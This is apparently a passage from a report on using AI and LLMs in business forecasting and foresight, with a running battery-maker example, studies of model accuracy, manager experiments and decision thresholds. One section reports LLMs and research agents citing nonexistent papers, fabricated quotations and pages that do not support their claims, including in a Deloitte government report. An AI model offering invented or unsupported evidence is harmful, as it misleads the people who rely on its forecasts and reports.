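Conditional forecasts can reduce this problem. The battery maker could ask for one forecast of sodium's share if companies build only the factories they have already announced, and another if they build twice as many. It could also watch new orders for signs that others are acting on the same forecast. However, a forecast's effect on investment is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same market without the forecast.

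### Rare successes and rare disasters

Most models are trained to minimise their average error, which can make them miss the few outcomes that matter most. Suppose the battery maker is considering 100 new chemistries, one of which will earn $10 billion while the rest earn nothing. A model correctly narrows the search to five, each with a 20% chance of being the winner and so an expected revenue of $2 billion.

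| Forecast | Average absolute error | Average squared error (billions of dollars, squared) |
|---|---|---|
| $0 for all 100 | $100 million | 1.0 |
| $2 billion for the five, $0 for the rest | $160 million | 0.8 |

The useless forecast scores better on absolute error because each chemistry, even among the best five, will most likely earn nothing. Squared error favours the useful forecast, but a single enormous success dominates the total, so a different model may score best when one more success enters the data.

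Rare disasters also cause forecasts to fail. The first version of Google Flu Trends missed the 2009 swine-flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual winter pattern. Many business records contain no comparable event for a model to learn from. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, 20 years of data have about a 67% chance of containing none.

Managers can ask for the probability of an extreme outcome as well as a single best estimate. To benefit from rare successes, they can make small investments in several candidates, such as $10 million in each of the five chemistries. To prepare for rare disasters, they can check whether the company would survive one, whatever its probability. They would still have to guess how extreme the best or worst case could be, since it may exceed anything in the data.

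### Evidence that does not exist

LLMs can also introduce errors by supporting a forecast with fabricated evidence. In October 2025, the Australian business of the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of the $290,000 cost of a government report. According to Paoli (2025), the report cited academic papers that did not exist and a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. Fortune (2025) reports that Deloitte acknowledged using an LLM but said the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. If so, the findings never depended on the false references, and any reader who took them as a sign of careful research was mistaken.

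Some fake sources are easy to catch. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked web addresses cited by ten LLMs and research agents. Between 3% and 13% had probably never existed, depending on the system. With a tool for checking links, three models reduced confirmed dead links to under 1% of the addresses in their answers.

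A cited page may not support the claim even when the link works. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 LLMs on research questions. At least 94% of the leading models' links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, which let the models search more, reduced the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

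These figures may overstate the problem because the researchers' program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and the automatic checker counted uncertain cases as unsupported. But the fall with more searching is too large to dismiss, and Bridgewater's finding that repeated search improves forecasts does not show that each cited fact is right.

Stronger models still seem to make mistakes, but of a different kind. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) found that the main failure in two systems built on stronger models was faulty citation by the agent that assembled the final report, while a system using smaller models invented content at every stage. If the battery maker's forecaster raises the chance of regulatory approval from 50% to 80% because "two other regulators have approved the battery", an employee should open both sources before anyone acts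 on the change. This catches false evidence, but it can't reveal an important document the system never found.

### Answers that depend on the wording

Companies also use LLMs to turn text into data, for example by scoring how strongly rivals' reports suggest a move into sodium. Small changes to the prompt can alter these scores. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports demonstrations in which choices such as the prompt's wording or the model used shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points. A company could therefore mistake the effect of a reworded prompt for a trend in its industry.

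Some systems are less sensitive to wording. *KairosAgent* (2026) describes a forecasting system whose reasoning accuracy changed by at most 1.95 percentage points when researchers reworded its tool-use instructions without changing their meaning. A manager who rewords a question, however, may change its meaning without noticing.

Camuffo and colleagues recommend defining each score clearly, then combining results from several prompts, repeated runs and different models. If ten reasonable wordings of the prompt give probabilities from 40% to 80%, the battery maker should not treat the average of 60% as precise. Averaging also cannot correct a bias that all ten wordings share.

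The wording of answers can mislead people too. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that readers tend to underestimate the probability an LLM assigns to an event when it uses negative terms such as "unlikely". A manager might read that a factory fire is unlikely and assume a 10% chance when the model's estimate is 25%. Asking for a number avoids this misunderstanding, although the number may still be wrong.

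### Different models, similar mistakes

A company that checks one model's forecasts against several others may still miss its errors, because the models tend to make similar ones. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If each model's errors vary equally, averaging three models with that correlation reduces the variance only as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters would.

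Spiro defined the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, coded 0 or 1. All three models were scored against the same outcomes, so this definition probably makes them look more alike than they are. If two people forecast the same coin tosses and always answer close to 50%, their errors will be almost perfectly correlated even if they never copy each other. The models were also fairly old, and the training data of some may have contained the answers, although excluding questions with signs of this leakage barely changed the result.

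Newer studies have also found that different models make very similar forecasts. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models' probabilities for 104 football matches had an average correlation of 0.943, and averaging them helped only a little. Some of this similarity is harmless, because good forecasters should agree when one team is clearly stronger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives more direct evidence of shared errors, using multiple-choice questions. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This happened more often among more accurate models and among those from the same developer.

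A model that differs from the others can therefore be worth including even if it isn't the most accurate. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) analysed Mantic's mix of five forecasts on 113 questions. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but leaving it out reduced the score of the best available mix by about 1.7 points on Metaculus's scale. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro reduced it by less than 0.1 points. The sample was small, so the exact sizes of these reductions are uncertain.

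Giving each model different evidence can also help. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cites research in which this kept models from simply following one another and led them to make larger revisions to their forecasts. The battery maker could give one model patents, another trade news and a third supplier contracts. The models' training data would still overlap, so they could all make the same mistake about how drivers choose a car.

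Shared errors become more dangerous if competitors rely on the same few models. Spiro looked for signs that LLMs had influenced human forecasts on Metaculus after ChatGPT's release and found no clear effect, but the test was too small to rule one out. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and managers may defer to a model more readily than they do. If five battery makers use similar models that predict sodium will be scarce in 2030, each may build a factory, and together they could produce a glut.

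## How do organisations use these forecasts, and do their decisions improve?

Most foresight specialists now use AI, mainly to read documents and draft text, and it saves them time on those tasks. There is good evidence that some models forecast better than managers. There is much less evidence that managers forecast better with a model's help, and almost none that their organisations then make better decisions.

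### What foresight specialists use AI for

In mid-2025 the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. The Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) reports that two-thirds of them already used AI in their work. Of those users, 69% used it to analyse or group trends, 63% to develop scenarios and 60% for horizon scanning. Far fewer used it for predictive modelling or forecasting. The share was highest in civil-society organisations, at 33% of AI users.

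Most of the experts used AI for simple research tasks, such as summarising documents. A smaller group asked it to criticise their ideas or suggest scenarios. Very few had built it into their whole process, with programs that collect signals automatically and feed them into scenarios.

Users most often named saving time as a benefit (39%), while only 7% named better quality or wider scope. The main complaint was that AI's output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal (30%), and another 12% objected that they could not see its sources or reasoning. Some also thought AI handles unlikely events and disruptions poorly because it draws on existing knowledge. That view fits the low scores on BackTrend.

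The experts came from networks run by the two organisations and the Dubai Future Foundation, so the survey mostly covers people who produce foresight, not the managers who receive it. It also relies on their impressions. For example, 43% of users called AI essential or highly useful, compared with 16% of non-users. The World Economic Forum concludes that experience makes people value AI more, but people who expected it to be useful were probably more likely to try it. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so some complaints may be out of date.

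### One company's process, with and without AI

The German engineering company Siemens says in *The next era of generative AI* (2025) that it scans for new technology trends and turns the findings into briefings with its experts' opinions and several future scenarios.

Siemens Professional Education, a training unit, has run a process called Trend Radar since 2019. In a 2026 paper in *Futures*, René Rohrbeck, Stephan Szuppa and Julia Schmidt compared the 2023 cycle, which people ran without AI, with the 2025 cycle. In 2025, staff still set the scope and chose trustworthy reports. AI then extracted trends from the reports, merged duplicates and drafted a profile of each trend. It also proposed initiatives for the unit, and staff asked 57 experts to challenge them.

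| | 2023, without AI | 2025, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time to draft one trend profile | About 3.5 hours | About 1.25 hours |
| External reports analysed | 3 | 16 |
| Trends on the long list | 73 | 87 |
| Initiatives given priority | 4 | 8 |

Routine scanning and analysis work fell by about half, but the whole cycle took as long as before because it followed the company's annual planning calendar. Spending on outside advice and software rose moderately.

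Analysing five times as many reports added only 19% more trends, so the extra reports probably repeated much of what was in the first few. Using more reports still reduces the risk of missing something important. A trend needed two independent sources to reach the long list, which keeps out rumours but would also exclude a weak signal that appeared in only one report.

Eight initiatives may not be better than four. One participant said that with more options, everything starts to look relevant. Nobody yet knows whether the 2025 trends were better chosen than the 2023 trends, or whether the initiatives will succeed. Szuppa also works for the unit, and other changes there over the two years may have contributed to the increase.

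Public bodies have also added AI to existing methods. In 2025, the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future published an AI-assisted study of how humanoid robots could affect society up to the 2040s. The study used the Radical Technology Inquirer, an established method for assessing new technologies. At the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, as at Siemens, staff check what the software finds.

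### How much time does AI save?

Estimates of the savings vary widely. *Outsmarting uncertainty*, a Queensland University of Technology web page about a 2025 study, advertises a 60% cut in the cost of foresight. The World Economic Forum reports that simple uses of AI speed up work by only about 10% to 15%.

The estimates may differ partly because they cover different amounts of the process. At Siemens, the time to draft a trend profile fell by 64%. If drafting took a fifth of all the work and nothing else changed, total work would fall by only about 13%. Interviews and meetings are harder to shorten, and cutting them could make the results less useful. A participant at Siemens said that speed was worthless if people did not trust the results or feel involved. Staff also need time to check for invented evidence, which was harder at Siemens because the system did not link each statement to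 its source passage.

### Do people forecast better with AI?

The best evidence that AI improves forecasts comes from models used alone, such as those that outperformed managers in the Kickstarter tournament run by Csaszar and colleagues. Averaging the best model's ranking with the best investor's did not improve on the model's ranking. But managers usually use AI differently, discussing a decision with it and then making their own forecast.

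*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 348 people who had held jobs involving decisions about business strategy. Participants watched videos from two Kickstarter campaigns, one for a water-filter bottle and one for a device that charges and stores gadgets at a power socket. They listed the strengths and weaknesses of each and predicted which would succeed. The bottle succeeded and the other product failed. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use GPT-4o, and some to a time limit of three minutes per product.

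The LLM gave people a broader but shallower view of the problem. Without a time limit, the average number of categories in their lists, such as costs or market size, rose from 4.1 to 9.4 across the two products, while the number of points per category fell from 2.4 to 1.6. The share of points about topics other than customers and marketing, such as competition and costs, rose from 17% to 42%. Users also reported more information overload and felt less ownership of their lists.

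| Share who picked the right product | Without the LLM | With the LLM |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 62% | 66% |
| Three minutes per product | 54% | 65% |

Neither increase was statistically significant. Combining the two rows gives an improvement of about 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 18. The study therefore did not show that the LLM helped, but it could not rule out a large benefit.

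Everyone judged the same two products, so the result may be specific to those products. For example, if the LLM favoured bottles, its users would look more skilful. The researchers also told the LLM to use only information from the videos, and GPT-4o is now an old model. A manager with a current model that can search for evidence might do better.

The experiment shows that a broader analysis need not produce a better forecast. Muraro and Salles-Filho (2024) had similarly argued, in *Big data, machine learning and uncertainty in foresight studies*, that machine learning would probably change how people expect events to unfold, and so what they decide, without necessarily making those expectations more accurate.

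### More confidence, but not always better plans

The design of the tool may also affect how critically people use it. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, asked 976 managers to plan a profitable start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. Each manager wrote a plan alone, estimated its chance of success, and then revised both. Roughly a third worked without AI, others used GPT-4o as an ordinary chatbot, and the rest used Aristotle, a tool built on the same model. In Aristotle, one AI agent routed each request to either a second agent that proposed business theories or a third that explained and coached. Two experts rated the plans from 1 to 5 without knowing which had involved AI.

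Using the chatbot raised the experts' ratings of plans by 0.26 points on average compared with working alone. Using Aristotle did not raise the ratings, but its users' own estimates of their plans' success rose by 3.3 percentage points more than those of people without AI.

Among the 184 managers with at least ten years of experience, Aristotle raised the experts' ratings by 0.42 points. They more often asked it to evaluate or refine their ideas. Among the 113 participants with PhDs, it raised their own estimates of success by 8.4 points but did not significantly improve quality. The PhDs more often asked it to do the whole task.

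Camuffo and colleagues conclude that a tool should suit its users, and that experienced managers improved "without confidence inflation". But these managers' confidence rose by a statistically significant 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, which contradicts the second conclusion. The improvement in the managers' plans could also be due to chance, because it only just passed the usual 5% significance threshold (p = 0.046) and the researchers tested many combinations of groups and outcomes.

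Participants' ratings of how readily they relied on automated advice also rose, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale with the chatbot and by 0.18 with Aristotle. The researchers suggest that Aristotle's structured approach may have limited blind reliance. That is plausible, but asking people about their reliance is a much weaker test than giving them bad advice and counting how many reject it.

As in this experiment, managers at the battery maker could write down their own probability before consulting a model, which would cost nothing. They could later check whether the model made them more accurate or only more confident.

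### Do companies with better foresight earn more?

Nobody ran the food-waste plans as businesses, so the decisions could be judged only by expert ratings. The profits of companies with strong foresight would be more direct evidence. Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, surveyed 83 large European companies in 2008 and examined their results in 2015.

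The researchers scored how much foresight each company needed, based on how complex and changeable its business environment was. They then scored the company's practices for noticing change, working out what it meant, and testing responses, and took the lowest of these three scores as its overall level. Companies whose practices matched their needs counted as "vigilant".

In 2015 the vigilant companies averaged 16% profitability, compared with 12% for the average company. Among the 42 publicly listed companies, the market value of the vigilant ones had grown by 75% on average, compared with 25% for all 42. Companies with more foresight than they seemed to need were about as unprofitable as those with slightly too little.

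Rohrbeck and Kum call this strong evidence that foresight improves performance, but other explanations are possible. Capable managers may be good at both scanning for new technologies and running factories. The researchers did not control for research and development spending or past performance, and recommend that later studies do so. The study also covered only 83 of the 467 companies invited, and 13 of the 83 had no profit data for 2015. If some of those 13 had gone out of business, the averages would leave out the worst results.

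The researchers checked whether companies had better foresight because they were already successful and could afford it. In 2008 the most profitable companies were less prepared than the least profitable ones, which counts against that explanation. But companies with unusually poor results tend to recover somewhat whatever they do, so some of the vigilant companies' later improvement may have happened anyway. Such a recovery cannot easily explain why they finished above average.

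The statistics are weak too. Rohrbeck and Kum treated any difference above 15% as significant instead of calculating how likely it was to arise by chance. Their analysis of how profit rankings changed included only about 20 vigilant companies, eight of which moved up. Even if foresight caused the higher profits, the survey cannot show that adding AI would raise them further, because it took place long before LLMs.

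A company that makes many similar decisions could run a better test itself. The battery maker could randomly choose half of its 200 yearly supply contracts, give the managers responsible for them AI forecasts of material prices, and compare the costs of the two halves at the end of the year. The test would not work for a decision the company makes only once, such as whether to build a sodium plant.

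### From a probability to a decision

Managers can use a forecast only if they know what probability would make them act. Suppose the battery maker can pay $1 million for the right to buy sodium-ion cells at a fixed price next year. If the regulator approves its rival's battery, demand for these cells will jump and the option will save $8 million. Otherwise it will be worthless. Buying pays on average if

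probability of approval × $8 million > $1 million

The threshold is therefore 1/8, or 12.5%. At a 20% chance of approval, the expected saving is $1.6 million, so buying gains $600,000 on average. At 10%, the expected saving is $800,000, so buying loses $200,000 on average.

A more accurate forecast is worth paying for only if it changes what the company does. Suppose the battery maker considers many such options and the events happen 20% of the time. The table compares three sets of perfectly calibrated forecasts.

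| Forecasts | Brier score (lower is better) | Best decision | Average gain per option considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for every option | 0.160 | Buy all | $600,000 |
| 25% for half, 15% for the rest | 0.158 | Buy all | $600,000 |
| 35% for half, 5% for the rest | 0.138 | Buy only the first half | $900,000 |

The second set of forecasts is more accurate than the first but adds nothing, because every probability is still above 12.5%. The third adds $300,000 per option because it identifies which options to refuse. A supplier that advertises a better Brier score may therefore be selling an improvement the battery maker cannot use.

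The threshold also depends on the other estimates. If the option would save only $4 million, the threshold rises to 25%. If an $8 million loss could bankrupt the company, buying the option might be sensible even when the chance of needing it is below 12.5%, much as people insure their homes even though they pay more in premiums, on average, than they receive in claims. Small forecast errors near the threshold matter less. If the forecast is 10% and the true chance is 15%, refusing the option costs $200,000 on average.

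Managers should also set a date to review the decision, ideally just after important news is due. Suppose the chance of approval is 10% today, and a fire-test report in June will either raise it to 30% or lower it to 5%. The report has a 20% chance of being favourable. If the option will still cost $1 million in June, the company should wait, then buy only if the report is favourable. Buying after a favourable report would gain $1.4 million on average, so waiting is worth 0.2 × $1.4 million, or $280,000. Buying today would lose $200,000 on average, and rejecting the option for good would gain nothing. If the supplier might raise the price before June, waiting is worth less.

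The company could let a model update the probability every week while a named manager decides whether to buy. Chatterji and colleagues distinguish what AI can do from how much discretion an organisation gives it, and expect that discretion to depend on verification and governance as well as ability. Recording the forecast, threshold and decision each time would make verification easier and help managers tell a bad decision from bad luck, since an option bought at a 20% chance of approval will turn out worthless four times in five.

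### When every rival has the same forecast

Felipe Csaszar, quoted in the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, expects cheap AI forecasts to change what gives a company an advantage. If every company can buy good forecasts, companies will have to compete on other things, such as how they use them.

The battery maker's option shows why. Suppose the supplier will sell it to only one company, and several similar battery makers have the same 20% forecast. Each would pay up to $1.6 million, so bidding should push the price close to that figure. The threshold for buying then rises to about 20%, and the winner can expect almost no gain. A company without the forecast could still lose out, for example by accepting $1 million for an option it already owned.

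A company can still gain if the option is worth more to it than to its rivals. If the option would save one company $12 million, rather than the $8 million it would save the others, it is worth $2.4 million to that company at the same 20% forecast. That company could outbid the others at about $1.6 million and expect to gain $800,000. Similarly, if the battery maker's own tests justify a 35% forecast, the option is worth $2.8 million to it, and it can expect to gain $1.2 million at the same price.

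Camuffo and colleagues argue that companies can also gain an advantage by designing their own AI systems. Their experiment provides limited support for this claim, since Aristotle did worse on average than the ordinary chatbot and its benefit for experienced managers is uncertain. Rivals could also copy a successful design.

It is unclear whether using the same models will make companies think more alike. In the experiment by Kanis and colleagues, LLM users' lists of strengths and weaknesses were less like the average participant's. This may not mean that their thinking was more varied, because the LLM greatly increased the number of categories they covered, and lists with more categories tended to be further from the average. The average also included people without the LLM, so distance from it does not measure how closely LLM users resembled one another.

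An organisation can benefit from a forecast even if its rivals have the same one. If battery makers share a forecast that a new cathode material is likely to cause fires, they can all save money by avoiding it.
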